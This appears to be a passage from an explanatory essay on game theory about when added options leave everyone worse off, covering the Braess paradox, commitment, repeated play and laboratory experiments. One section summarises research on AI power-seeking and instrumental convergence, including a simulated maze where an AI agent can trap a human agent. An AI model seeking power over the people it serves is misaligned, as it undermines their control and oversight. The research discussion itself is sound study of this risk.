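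Suppose the shortcut in the network with 4,000 drivers has always been there but nobody knows about it, so every trip takes 65 minutes. If 1,000 drivers discover it, their trips fall to 50 minutes and everyone else's rise to 70. If 2,500 know, their trips take 65 minutes, the same as when nobody knew. If 3,000 know, their trips take 70 minutes and the other 1,000 drivers' trips take 80. The informed drivers are then worse off than when nobody knew, although no single driver would gain by forgetting the shortcut.

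### Games without roads

For games in general, the blog post *How Often Does Taking Away Options Help?* reports a small simulation using two-player games with random payoffs. The simulation deleted one of the first player's options and compared each player's average payoff over all the Nash equilibria before and after. Losing an option usually helped the first player less than a third of the time, and helped most often when both players had many options. It helped the other player about half the time.

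We can learn little from these rates about how often an option harms everyone. The post reports a separate rate for each player, not how often both gain. If the rates were exactly a third and a half, both players could gain in anywhere from none of the games to a third of them. The simulation also removes an option from only one player. In hold and grab, taking "grab" from Ann alone lowers her payoff from 1 to 0 and raises Bob's from 1 to 5, but taking it from both would raise each payoff to 3. The method would therefore miss the loss in a prisoner's dilemma.

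Averaging over equilibria causes a different problem. In Hi-lo, the average equilibrium payoff is about 4. Removing "low" from one player raises it to 10, which counts as a gain for both players even though they could already have earned 10. The results also depend on which games are drawn, as one commenter objected. Random payoffs don't particularly resemble those of drivers or rival firms.

Well-chosen options can also protect a good equilibrium, as Geffner and Tennenholtz show with an example in which three pirates share 300 coins. Each pirate can cooperate or defect. If all cooperate, each gets 100. If exactly two defect, they overpower the third and take 150 each, so any two pirates have a reason to conspire. The designer then adds a third option, "betray". If one pirate defects and another betrays him, the betrayer takes all 300 coins, but if two pirates betray each other, the third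 gets everything. Two pirates who agree to defect can no longer trust each other, because either would double his share by betraying the other. Geffner and Tennenholtz point out that a designer could bluff about the new option's existence, since nobody uses it while all three cooperate.

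## Two ways an extra option does harm: costs to others and lost commitments

In hold and grab and in the Braess network, players harm each other by using the new option (an externality). An added option can also hurt everyone even if no one uses it. If others expect the player who has it to use it, they may protect themselves in advance, and that player loses the benefits of their trust.

Suppose an investor can put money into a business run by a partner, or stay out. At first the partner can only share the proceeds. Investing pays each of them 2 and staying out pays each 0, so the investor invests. Then the partner gains the option of keeping everything, which would pay the partner 3 and the investor −1. Once the money is in, the partner would prefer 3 to 2. The investor foresees this and stays out, so both get 0 and the partner never gets to use the new option.

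### A test that separates them

An option does harm through lost commitment if some player would gain by visibly discarding it before the others choose, with everyone else's options unchanged. Otherwise, the harm comes from costs to others. The partner would gain by giving up the option of keeping everything, getting 2 instead of 0. In hold and grab, nobody would gain, because if Ann discards "grab", Bob still grabs and she gets 0 instead of 1. A driver who gave up the Braess shortcut would take 85 minutes instead of 80, because the other 3,999 would still use it.

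The partner therefore needs only a way to bind himself, and it is in his interest to look for one, whereas Ann and Bob need something that binds them both.

Suppose only one player receives a new option and ends up worse off. If each game has a single equilibrium, that player would always gain by discarding the option, because doing so restores the old game. An option can therefore hurt everyone through externalities alone only if at least two players receive it.

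Whether anyone uses the option is a less reliable guide. In *Commitment games revisited*, Ishii (2022) discusses a game where only one player faces a temptation. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob plays a | Bob plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays a** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann plays b** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Option b is dominant for Ann, and Bob does best by matching her, so both play b and get 1. If Ann discards b, Bob matches her with a, and both get 2. Although Ann uses b in equilibrium, the harm comes from a lost commitment, because Bob would have played a if he could have been sure that Ann would too.

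The reverse can happen too. In Hi-lo, both players get 10 if both choose high and 1 if both choose low. Now each player gains a third option, "poach", which pays 11 against high and 0 against anything else. A player who chooses high against a poacher gets 0, and one who chooses low gets 1. Both choosing high is no longer an equilibrium, and the only one left is for both to choose low. Nobody poaches in that equilibrium, but Ann would gain nothing by giving up the option alone, because Bob would still poach if she chose high.

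This example requires a game that already had a bad equilibrium. Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2005), in *More strategies, more Nash equilibria*, prove that an equilibrium survives when players lose options, as long as the choices that make it up are still available. So if players choose simultaneously and an equilibrium of the expanded game uses only old options, it was already an equilibrium of the old game. In the investment game, by contrast, the partner moves second, and the unused option matters because it is part of the partner's plan for what to do if the money arrives.

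### Who loses from a bridge, a tax or a price cut

The economist Thomas Schelling made lost commitments a central subject of bargaining theory. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". One of his examples is an army that burns the bridges behind it.

Suppose an army holds a river bank, with a bridge at its back. If the enemy stays away, the army gets 2 and the enemy 0. If the enemy attacks and the army retreats, the army gets 0 and the enemy 2. If they fight, each gets −1. While the bridge stands, the army would retreat from an attack, so the enemy attacks. If the army burns the bridge where the enemy can see it, the army would have to fight if attacked, so the enemy stays away. Burning the bridge raises the army's payoff from 0 to 2 and lowers the enemy's from 2 to 0, so the bridge meets the test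 for a lost commitment but harms only the army.

Governments face a version of the partner's problem. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government that always does what is best from the present moment onward can end up with worse results than one that follows a fixed rule. Once an oil company has drilled its wells, taxing away its "excessive" profits does not undo the drilling, but companies that expect such a tax drill less. When a company gives up a profitable project for this reason, it loses the profit, and the government loses the revenue and the oil. Kydland and Prescott suspected that fear of future price controls was already holding back investment in oil, though they offered no measurements. They also argued that workers who control a government might choose a constitution that stops them from seizing capital, because people would then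 save more and wages would rise.

Economists call this problem time inconsistency: the plan that is best at the start is no longer the best one to carry out later. It need not involve greed or conflict. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that Kydland and Prescott's result holds even in a society of identical households. Their main example is inflation, which in their model lowers unemployment only when it exceeds what people expected. Suppose each point of unexpected inflation cuts unemployment by one point, and the public's loss is

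(inflation)² + 4 × unemployment.

The government then does best by choosing 2% inflation, whatever people expect, because beyond that the first term grows faster than the second shrinks. People come to expect 2%, so unemployment stays at its normal rate. The public's loss is 4 higher than it would be if the government could not inflate at all.

Sometimes the people who anticipate the government's choice gain from it. Kydland and Prescott describe a flood plain that would be best left without houses. If people build there, the government will find it worthwhile to put up dams and levees. People know this, so they build. Taxpayers bear the cost, while those who wanted to live by the river may be better off.

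Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good has a similar problem. Suppose 100 buyers value the good at 10 each, another 100 value it at 4, and it costs nothing to make. At a fixed price of 10 the seller earns 1,000, and at 4 it earns 800. But if the seller can change the price at any time, it will want to cut the price to 4 once the first group has bought. Buyers who hardly mind a short wait won't pay much more than 4 before the cut, so the seller earns little more than 800. It would gain nearly 200 by giving up the power to cut prices. That power benefits the first group, who each pay nearly 6 less because of it.

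### Seen, binding and made first

Schelling illustrates commitment with the example of a house buyer. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now leave him worse off than walking away, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

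The bet works only if the seller knows about it. Schelling mentions trucks with signs announcing that the driver does not control the alarm and locks. A robber gains nothing by threatening a driver who can't open the truck, but a robber who doesn't know that may try.

The bet must also be hard to undo. Otherwise the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell for $16,000 if the third party refuses. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that reaching them all would cost too much. Kydland and Prescott propose making government policy hard to change quickly, by having Congress set monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after a two-year delay. A commitment can also leave the option available but make it less attractive. In the investment game, a contract that fines the partner more than 1 for keeping everything is enough, because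 sharing then pays more.

Finally, the commitment must come before the other side's. If the seller has already bound himself to accept no less than $19,000, the buyer's bet guarantees only that there will be no sale. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, each of whom may sign a final offer before the other's arrives. In the army example, if the enemy had already made its attack irreversible, it would meet an army that could not retreat, and both would get −1.

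In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he had the idea as a graduate student and then continually saw it at work in foreign-aid and military negotiations. His evidence from practice is anecdotal. Union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks may be making it harder for themselves to concede, but he admits that observers can seldom tell whether this is deliberate.

An outsider can also bind a player. The blog post *How Often Does Taking Away Options Help?* describes two drivers heading straight for each other. Someone removes the steering wheel from one car, so that driver can no longer swerve and the other has to. An opponent who takes away a player's options can therefore help that player. *When does restricting your opponent's freedom hurt you?* (Pei, 2016) gives an example in which a player who can remove only a limited number of an opponent's options does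 better by removing none.

### Adding a round of commitment before play

Game theorists have studied what happens when every player can discard options before the game begins. Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006), in *Bilateral Commitment*, consider two players who each choose a number from a range, such as a price or a tax rate. Both players first narrow their ranges simultaneously, and then each picks a number from what is left.

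Every equilibrium of the original game survives, because each player can commit to their equilibrium choice. New outcomes also become possible, but in each of them at least one player's choice is the best reply to the other's from the full original range. If commitments kept both players from choices they preferred, one of them could do better by committing to a number slightly closer to their preference. The other's choice would not move, because that player's own limit would still hold it in place. Commitments in this setting can therefore restrain at most one player's temptation. Bade and colleagues find that the outcomes are almost always inefficient, meaning that some other pair of choices would be better for both players.

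The hold-and-grab game has the same difficulty because both players would have to give up grabbing, even though the game's options are not numbers in a range.

Playing the game twice changes this. With no commitments, both players grab in both rounds and get 2 in total. Suppose Ann visibly discards every plan except holding in the first round and then holding again only if Bob held. Bob's best reply is to hold first and grab second, for a total of 8. Ann gets 3 instead of 2, and no other pair of plans would make both of them better off. Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, shows more generally that the power to commit can lead to efficient outcomes in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times.

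More rounds of commitment make no difference in Bade and colleagues' setting, but they can when players choose from short lists. Ishii constructs a game with five options each, a to e, whose only equilibrium pays both players 1. With one round of commitment, and no randomising over what to discard, the best they can reach is 2 each. With four rounds they can take turns:

| Commitment | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
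|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Ann discards e | 2 | 2 |
| Bob discards d and e | 3 | 4 |
| Ann discards c and d | 6 | 5 |
| Bob discards b and c | 9 | 10 |

Each step removes a temptation that had made the other player's next step too risky. In the final outcome, each player would rather switch to an option they gave up, so the commitments restrain both of them. The payoffs were chosen to make this sequence work, and few real situations are likely to allow one like it.

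The order in which players commit can also help. In *Sequential commitment games*, Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz (2017) study games in which players move in turn and can commit in advance to what they will do at each point. For two players who are never indifferent between outcomes, they find an order of commitments that always leads to an efficient result. In the investment game, it is enough for the partner to commit to sharing before the investor decides.

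The power to discard an option can help even when nobody uses it. *Coordinating by Not Committing* (Dutta and Ishii, 2013) models players who can discard options over several periods, with a small penalty each time. In games like Hi-lo, the only equilibrium outcome in this model is the best one, and players can reach it without discarding anything. A player who expected both to choose low could discard low, and the other would then choose high. If she keeps low, the other can infer that she already expects high. The penalty matters because without it both players might commit to low at the same time. Dutta and Ishii prove the result for pure coordination games and for a class that includes the stag hunt, in which cooperation pays best but is risky to attempt alone. They caution that it doesn't extend to games in general.

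### Cases with both kinds of harm

Tax competition combines costs to others with lost commitments. Suppose two countries each hold 20 units of capital, and one unit moves from the higher-tax country to the lower-tax one for each percentage point of difference between their tax rates. Each country wants only revenue. While a treaty fixes both rates at 30%, each collects 6 units.

If the treaty lapses, a country whose neighbor charges 30% collects the most by charging 25%, which lets it hold 25 units and collect 6.25. The other country then has reason to cut its rate too, and the cuts stop when both charge 20% and collect 4 each.

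If one country visibly binds itself never to go below 30%, the other sets its rate at 25% and collects 6.25. The first keeps 15 units of capital and collects 4.5, which is more than the 4 it collects without binding itself, so the freedom to cut taxes meets the test for a lost commitment. But the country recovers only 0.5 of the 2 it lost when the treaty lapsed, and no other commitment it could make alone would do better. Both countries have to give up low rates to get back to 6 each.

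Each country would also prefer the other to bind itself, because the country that stays free collects more. Bade and colleagues find the same preference for moving second in their model of tax competition. They suggest reading treaties as commitments to a range instead of a single figure, and cite the Kyoto Protocol, in which countries agreed to cut emissions by "at least" 5%.

### When an extra option is safe

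In a two-player zero-sum game, an extra option cannot hurt its owner. If players may randomise, each player's equilibrium payoff equals the most that player can guarantee, and having more options never lowers that guarantee. For the same reason, burning a bridge can't help in such a game. Discarding an option helps a player only if the opponent responds in a way that suits that player better, but whatever suits one player hurts the other. The army gained by burning its bridge because a fight would have been bad for both sides.

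This protection does not extend to zero-sum games with three players. Suppose a bystander joins the investment game, makes no choices, and receives minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. All payoffs then add up to zero, but the option of keeping everything still lowers the partner's payoff from 2 to 0.

In a common-interest game, where every outcome gives all players the same payoff, adding options cannot make the best equilibrium worse. The outcome with the highest payoff is always an equilibrium, because no player can gain by changing their choice, and extra options cannot lower that highest payoff. The worst equilibrium can still get worse, as it does when low is added to Hi-lo. If all 4,000 drivers in the Braess network cared only about the average travel time, the planner's best pattern would be an equilibrium. Opening the shortcut could then cut the average trip from 65 minutes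 to 64.7, although the drivers might still settle into a worse pattern.

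## Why each player still wants the option that hurts them all

The shortcut in the 4,000-driver network adds 15 minutes to every trip, yet no driver gains by staying off it. Suppose that using the shortcut requires a permit. One driver's trip then takes the following number of minutes:

| | Nobody else has a permit | Everybody else has one |
|---|---|---|
| **This driver has a permit** | 40 | 80 |
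| **This driver has none** | 65 | 85 |

A permit saves a driver 25 minutes when nobody else has one and 5 when everybody does. If k other drivers have permits, it saves 25 − k/200 minutes, so it is worth having however many others have one. All 4,000 drivers would still vote to abolish permits, because the trip takes 80 minutes when everyone has one and 65 when nobody does.

The reason to keep a permit can be weaker than this. With 6,000 drivers, only half use the shortcut and every route takes 90 minutes, so a driver who gave up a permit would neither lose nor gain anything. If the driver did gain, the harm would count as a lost commitment.

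The ranking in the table holds for a single driver, but it can fail for a group. In an example from *Informational Braess' Paradox*, one group of drivers learns of an extra link while everyone else's knowledge stays the same. Some of the group switch to the link, which slows a route that other drivers were using. Those drivers move to a direct road that the first group also uses, and everyone's travel time rises from 2.5 to 2.75. The group would gain if all its members forgot the link, though no member would gain by being the only one to forget it. A navigation company with those drivers as customers could shorten their trips by leaving the link off its map. This can't happen, whatever the travel times on the links, if the network is a chain of sections in which every route has a link that no other route uses. It can happen in any other network, and few real road networks are built as such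 chains.

### Giving it up alone, agreeing and keeping the agreement

Whether players "want" a harmful option can mean three different things. Would a player give it up alone? Would the player agree that everyone should give it up? And would the player keep that agreement if nobody enforced it? The answers differ between games:

| Option | Give it up alone? | Agree that all give it up? | Keep the agreement unenforced? |
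|---|---|---|---|
| The Braess shortcut | No: 80 minutes becomes 85 | Yes: 80 becomes 65 | No: cheating cuts 65 to 40 |
| The partner's option of keeping everything | Yes: payoff rises from 0 to 2 | Yes | No: cheating raises 2 to 3 |
| "Low" in Hi-lo, when both expect low | Yes: payoff rises from 1 to 10 | Yes | Yes: cheating cuts 10 to 0 |

A driver can sign a petition to close the shortcut and drive to work on it the next morning without contradiction, because the driver is asking for the road to be closed to everyone but choosing a route for only one car.

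An agreement need not include everyone. If m of the 4,000 drivers give up their permits together, their trips take 85 − m/200 minutes and the other drivers' trips take 80 − m/100. With more than 1,000 members, the group's trips take less than the 80 minutes they would take without an agreement. With 2,000 members, the members' trips take 75 minutes, but the other drivers' trips take only 60. Each member is therefore tempted to leave and save 15 minutes. That saving grows with the group, reaching 25 minutes when everyone has joined.

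### What follows for power-seeking

Some researchers expect artificial agents to seek power whatever their final goals, because power is useful for almost any goal. They call this instrumental convergence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes the claim precise for a single agent that maximises expected utility. He defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a larger set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. As with the traveller's three bridges, extra options can't lower the best value available, so an agent with randomly drawn goals is at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one.

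In the Braess paradox, the drivers would all be better off with one road fewer, but no single driver has a reason to give up access to it. While the others keep using the road, a driver's trip takes 80 minutes with access and 85 without.

The case is different when an extra option undermines a commitment. An army that burns the bridge behind it to deter an attack removes one of its actions but makes a better outcome possible, so its new set of reachable outcomes is not a subset of the old one. This is consistent with Tarsney's result, but it contradicts the looser idea that agents always try to keep their options open.

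We also can't always say which of two positions holds more power. Suppose an agent can either rule out one of four outcomes, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that dislikes only one outcome will rule it out. An agent that likes only one outcome will raise its chance to 1/2, because ruling out another outcome would raise it only to 1/3. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. He expects convergence to predict most for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and perhaps little in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out some pleasant ways of living. He also doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

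### Measuring power when several agents act

In Tarsney's sense of power, one person can have more without others having less. He imagines a group ordering pizza in which everyone would defer to any suggestion, so each person has complete power over the toppings. People compete for power when they want different things and won't defer, but he leaves open exactly when seeking power means taking it from others.

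In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos gives a definition for several players, developed with the AI researcher Alex Turner. A player's POWER is the highest expected reward the player could get against the others' current strategies, averaged over the goals the player might have. If each player's only possible goal is their payoff in hold and grab, Ann's POWER is 3 before the new option arrives, 5 if only she can grab, 1 if both players can, and 0 if only Bob can. These values put the four cases in the same order as the drivers' times.

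Stavrianos proves that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, their combined POWER is never less than that total and equals it only in equilibrium. Two beginners at chess can both have the power to win, because each could exploit the other's mistakes. As they improve, those chances disappear. The theorem doesn't cover hold and grab, where the new option lowers combined POWER in equilibrium from 6 to 2. For players with identical rewards, Stavrianos offers only a conjecture. Turner acknowledges that the definition of POWER also leaves out commitment, because it holds the other players' strategies fixed, and a commitment works by changing them.

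In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) measured POWER in a simulated maze of 31 cells. They trained an agent representing a human to pursue many randomly drawn goals, then froze its behaviour. Next, they trained an agent representing a powerful AI against it, with unrelated goals. Positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less, although neither could block the other's way. Across all pairs of positions, the correlation was −0.54 when both agents cared almost entirely about the next few steps, and −0.32 when they looked far ahead.

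Forbidding the agents to share a cell changed both correlations to about −0.45. The short-sighted agents now both benefited from staying apart, since each restricted the other's movement when they were close. But the far-sighted AI agent could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. These results show that agents with unrelated goals can still compete for power, at least in this maze. They are less relevant to harmful added options, because the human agent never adapts to the AI and an option that hurts everyone lowers both agents' power together.

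Later definitions differ mainly in their assumptions about other people. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) bases a person's power on their chance of reaching various goals, averaged over what others might want and do. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses the value a person can guarantee even when an adviser chooses its messages to do the most harm. Ann's guaranteed payoffs in hold and grab rank the four cases in the same order as her POWER, so she prefers to have the option under this measure too. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), an AI assistant that increases its user's power can reduce a bystander's. That model leaves out strategic responses, so it can show the bystander's loss of power but not the resulting equilibrium.

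### Repeated play and punishment

Players who meet again can punish each other for using a harmful option. Suppose Ann and Bob both hold until one of them grabs, and both grab in every round after that. A player who grabs first gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in each later round. Holding is worthwhile if they expect at least one more round on average, as they do when the chance of another round is always at least 1/2. If a single car on the shortcut always sent everyone back to it, a driver who broke an agreement to avoid it would save 25 minutes that day and lose 15 minutes on each later day. An average of two more mornings would then be enough to deter drivers.

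Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) credits Fudenberg and Maskin with a key version, which applies to patient players who see every move. Under these conditions, both cooperation and grabbing in every round can be equilibria. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, note that repetition can make the worst equilibrium worse.

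Four thousand drivers would find the threat hard to carry out, because one car on the shortcut adds only a hundredth of a minute to the trips of the others on a narrow link, and nobody could distinguish that from ordinary variation. Pai and colleagues study games in which players see only noisy signals and no one player's action changes the probability of any signal by much. They prove that, for a given level of patience, players in these games must stay close to an equilibrium of the one-shot game in every round. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) relate this limit to group size. In their model, cooperation is impossible when the information available per player is much smaller than the rate at which players discount the future.

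Punishing the whole group also hurts the people who cooperated. In *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions*, people sharing a natural resource can see the remaining stock but not who took too much, so any punishment has to fall on everyone. If the drivers all responded to a cheat by returning to the shortcut, everyone's trip would take 80 minutes, including the cheat's. Large groups are likely to contain someone who cheats regardless of the consequences. Sugaya and Wolitzky show in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* that cooperation survives such people only if the group can punish them more severely than it punishes everyone else.

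Records of each person's past behavior could help identify cheats, unless people can choose which records to show. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) proves that when players have this choice, those who live long enough will almost never cooperate. Players who expect to live longer normally have more reason to behave well, but they also collect more good records to show in place of bad ones. These results are about models, and real groups sometimes do better. The commons paper cites Elinor Ostrom's finding that some communities sharing resources cooperate even when they monitor each other imperfectly.

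### Binding agreements

An enforceable agreement works in a single round and can overcome a pure externality. Suppose it takes effect only when all 4,000 drivers sign. If the others sign, each driver faces 65 minutes by signing and 80 by refusing, so nobody can stay out and enjoy the emptier roads. But one stubborn driver can block the agreement. A binding majority vote avoids this, because the drivers who lose the vote have to comply too.

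Enforcement is easiest when someone can remove the option. A barrier across the shortcut stops every driver, so nobody has to find out who cheated. Limiting how often each person may use a shared resource is harder, because someone has to observe each person's use.

### Shared objectives

Players who all care about the group's total may give up a harmful option without any agreement. Suppose all 4,000 drivers are using the shortcut and one of them wants to minimise everybody's combined driving time. Returning to an old route adds 5 minutes to that driver's trip but saves the others about 40 minutes in total, so the driver returns. Even a driver who valued other people's time at just over an eighth of their own would do the same. If everyone valued other people's time at half their own, 2,000 drivers would use the shortcut in equilibrium and the average trip would take 67.5 minutes, close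 to the planner's 64.7.

The objective must be the same, though, and two copies of a program have different objectives if each tries to shorten its own user's trip. Sharing an objective also has risks. Li and Dennis warn in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* that agents trained only to maximise a common reward can concentrate power in a single agent, whose failure or sabotage would hurt them all. They propose training agents to limit that concentration directly.

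### Whether more capable agents would escape

More capable agents might coordinate well enough to avoid these losses, because they could detect cheating sooner, negotiate faster, and perhaps prove to each other that they will keep a promise. This is a good objection when a few agents deal with each other often and can see what the others did, since Ann and Bob need to expect only one more round.

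Better reasoning alone doesn't help Ann and Bob in a single round, because grabbing is already the correct choice for each of them. They need a way to observe or bind each other. Greater ability may give them one, but it may also make cheating easier to hide. In large groups, poor information limits cooperation even among players who reason perfectly.

If capable agents do escape, they will probably do it by giving up the option together, on terms each can check. An agent that would readily sign such an agreement could still refuse to give it up alone, just as a driver who votes to abolish permits will keep one as long as the others have theirs.

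## Laboratory experiments that gave people an extra option

In laboratory versions of the Braess network, most groups of drivers use the harmful shortcut rather than cooperate to avoid it. By contrast, two people who play a repeated prisoner's dilemma often cooperate, even when they know which round is the last and cooperation is not an equilibrium.

*Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009) reports the main study. Its first experiment used a smaller version of the network, with 18 players, all American students. Each of the two routes had a narrow link, which cost each player 10 points times the number of players on it, and a wide link, which always cost 210. With nine players on each route, a trip cost 90 + 210 = 300 points. The experiment then added a free link between the routes that let players use both narrow links. In equilibrium all 18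 do so, and a trip costs 180 + 180 = 360, because a player who switched back to an old route would have a cost of 180 + 210 = 390.

Players received 420 points in every round and kept the points the trip did not use up, so adding the link lowered the predicted payoff from 120 to 60. Three groups played 40 rounds without the link and then 40 with it, and three other groups did the reverse. After each round, players saw how many people had taken each route.

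On average, 14.82 of the 18 players took the new route. If the others split evenly between the old routes, a trip cost about 328 points on the shortcut and 374 on an old route, so players who stayed off the shortcut had a worse trip while making everyone else's quicker. Use of the shortcut grew with experience. *Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game* (Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues, 2007) reports that every player in all six groups was taking it by the fortieth round. The order of play made no difference. Players who had just spent 40 rounds on the old roads, where they could earn twice as much, moved to the shortcut too.

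A second experiment used a larger network with more than two original routes. The added links did harm there too, but the effect was weaker.

### Voting on the link

Aoki and colleagues repeated the simpler experiment with 144 students in Japan and asked them which network they wanted. After the students had played 40 rounds without the link and seen the new network, 83 preferred to have the link. The experimenters then opened it in all eight groups for 40 rounds, and every player earned less than before. When asked again, only 10 still wanted it. A majority in each group voted to remove the link, and over the last 40 rounds average payoffs returned to about 96 points, close to the maximum of 100.

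Like the drivers in the permit example, these players took the shortcut while it was open but voted to close it for everyone. But before trying it, most of them had judged it as someone choosing alone would, as an extra route they could always ignore.

Nine of the 10 players who still wanted the link were in the four groups that had been asked to pay towards it. The experimenters set up those groups to look for the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to stay with a project because one has already put money into it. The evidence is weak, because the overall difference between conditions fell just short of statistical significance.

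One player never used the shortcut. When the other 17 all use it, a player who stays off it earns 30 fewer points a round, and the others together earn 170 more. This player was largely responsible for raising the median payoff in that condition to 65, compared with the predicted 40.

### What players see of others' choices

In these small networks, players could work out everyone's route from their own travel cost. In *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, Gisches and Rapoport (2010) used a network with four original routes, where this was impossible. Ten groups of 18 players took part. Five groups saw everyone's routes and payoffs after each round, while players in the other five learned only their own payoff and how many others had taken the same route. Every group played 60 rounds with two extra links open, then 60 without them. In equilibrium, the extra links raise the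 cost of a trip from 190 to 240.

| Average payoff per round | Predicted without link(s) | Observed without | Predicted with link(s) | Observed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aoki and colleagues, all groups | 100 | 94.8 | 40 | 52.2 |
| Gisches and Rapoport, full information | 100 | 91.0 | 50 | 56.6 |
| Gisches and Rapoport, own route only | 100 | 93.5 | 50 | 62.9 |

With the links open, players with less information earned more than fully informed players because they were slower to abandon the old routes. The advantage had nearly disappeared by the last ten rounds, when the less informed players averaged 55.4 points and the fully informed players averaged 54.4.

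Players behaved very differently from one another, even though the totals moved towards equilibrium. In one typical group, one player kept the same route for all 60 rounds in each network, while four others switched almost every round. Gisches and Rapoport suggest that the few who kept using the old routes may have been inviting the others to follow, though hardly anyone did. The researchers reproduced the overall pattern with a simple learning model in which players favour routes that have paid well. Players can therefore end up near the equilibrium without calculating it.

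These groups did not cooperate, although pairs of players often do. Gisches and Rapoport attribute this to the number of players, since one person among 18 can do little to reward or punish the rest. They did not vary group size, so their experiment can't confirm this explanation.

Romano, Mosso and Merlone (2016), in *The Role of Incomplete Information and Others’ Choice in Reducing Traffic*, tried to weaken the paradox in a pilot study with 260 students. Each student saw preset feedback about seven supposed fellow players. Students took the shortcut less often when they could not compare their payoffs with others'. They took it more often when the other players seemed to be avoiding it, which Romano and colleagues describe as becoming more competitive.

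The payoffs alone could explain that second result. The shortcut cuts a trip from 40 minutes to 28 if the seven others keep to the old routes, but only from 52 to 49 if all seven use it. The study is also weak evidence about the paradox, because students played only eight rounds of each game for a chance to win a kilogram of chocolate, and their choices had no effect on the traffic they faced.

### What the experimenters chose

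Because only the link changes, these experiments give good evidence that people follow the incentives in a Braess network and end up worse off as a result.

These experiments don't show how common such losses are, because the experimenters picked networks in which theory predicts one. In the network Rapoport and Aoki used, the same link would help a group of 10, cutting the equilibrium cost of a trip from 260 points to 200. For 20 players, it raises the equilibrium cost from 310 to 400. In a 2006 experiment by Rapoport, Mak and Zwick, twelve groups of that size all converged on the shortcut. For 40 players, the link is predicted to add at most 10 points to a trip that costs 410 without it.

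The size of the reported losses also depends on how many points the experimenters give players at the start. Aoki's players started each round with 400 points, so a 20% increase in travel cost reduced their predicted payoff by 60%. Had they started with 1,000, the same increase would have reduced it by about 9%. Gisches and Rapoport say they set the starting sum to enlarge the effect.

Other experiments fit the view that harm depends on the network. *Network Architecture and Traffic Flows* (Morgan, Orzen and Sefton, 2007) compared the Braess paradox with the Pigou–Knight–Downs paradox, in which improving a congested road attracts enough traffic to cancel the improvement. Players' route changes undid the short-term gains in the Pigou–Knight–Downs case but reinforced the loss in the Braess case. Gisches and Rapoport describe this study's support for the Braess paradox as significant but weaker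 than the main study's.

Letting drivers change course during the trip is also an added option. Mak, Gisches and Rapoport (2014), in *Route vs. Segment*, had ten groups of 18 travel through a network with eight overlapping routes. Half the groups chose a whole route at the start, while the rest chose one segment at a time and saw the traffic at each junction. The equilibrium is the same in both conditions, at a cost of 100 per player, and the route patterns did not differ significantly. *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox* tested a network in which information during the trip should raise total travel costs, and found that it did.

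The network in *Route vs. Segment* has more than 3.3 billion equilibria, which differ only in who takes which route. Players had no way to agree on one, yet the number of players on each route soon came close to the equilibrium prediction. Equilibrium theory fails in the Traveler's Dilemma, but its success here makes it harder to dismiss the harm from added options as an artefact of the theory, at least for traffic.

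### Ants on a bridge

In *Braess's paradox in tandem-running ants*, Das Bairagya, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) looked for the paradox in animals that share a goal. When a colony of *Diacamma indicum* has to move, a few leaders guide their nestmates to the new nest one at a time and go back for more. The researchers built steel paths with narrow segments 20 cm long and wide ones 48 cm long. Ants that met head-on in a narrow segment delayed each other.

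Eight ant colonies moved along two routes, each with one narrow and one wide segment. Eight other colonies of similar size had the same routes plus a bridge that allowed a trip through both narrow segments. The time a colony took to move, divided by its number of ants, was significantly higher with the bridge. Leaders used the two routes equally when there was no bridge, but favoured the short route through both narrow segments when there was one.

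The ants may have been repeating the first route they found. In the researchers' model, a leader wanders at random until it reaches the other nest, then repeats that route with a probability of about 0.69 and otherwise explores again. Random wandering is more likely to find short routes, so about half of all trips go through both narrow segments. The simulated choices were statistically indistinguishable from the real ones. In the model, the bridge shortens the average route from 68 cm to about 56 cm, so the extra time probably came from congestion and not from ants taking the longest route.

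The experiment is good evidence that a new path can slow down a group with a common goal, but the cause seems to be a crude search rule rather than a conflict between individual and group interests. Das Bairagya and colleagues claim too much when they say that their work "unambiguously establishes" that the paradox can arise without individual selfishness. They had adjusted the path lengths by trial and error until colonies confined to narrow segments moved more slowly than colonies on the mixed routes, so a slower move was likely once the ants favoured the short route. More importantly, the leaders in the model ignore traffic, so a leader might have saved time by switching back to an old route, which a driver in the Braess equilibrium can't do.

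### An option to punish

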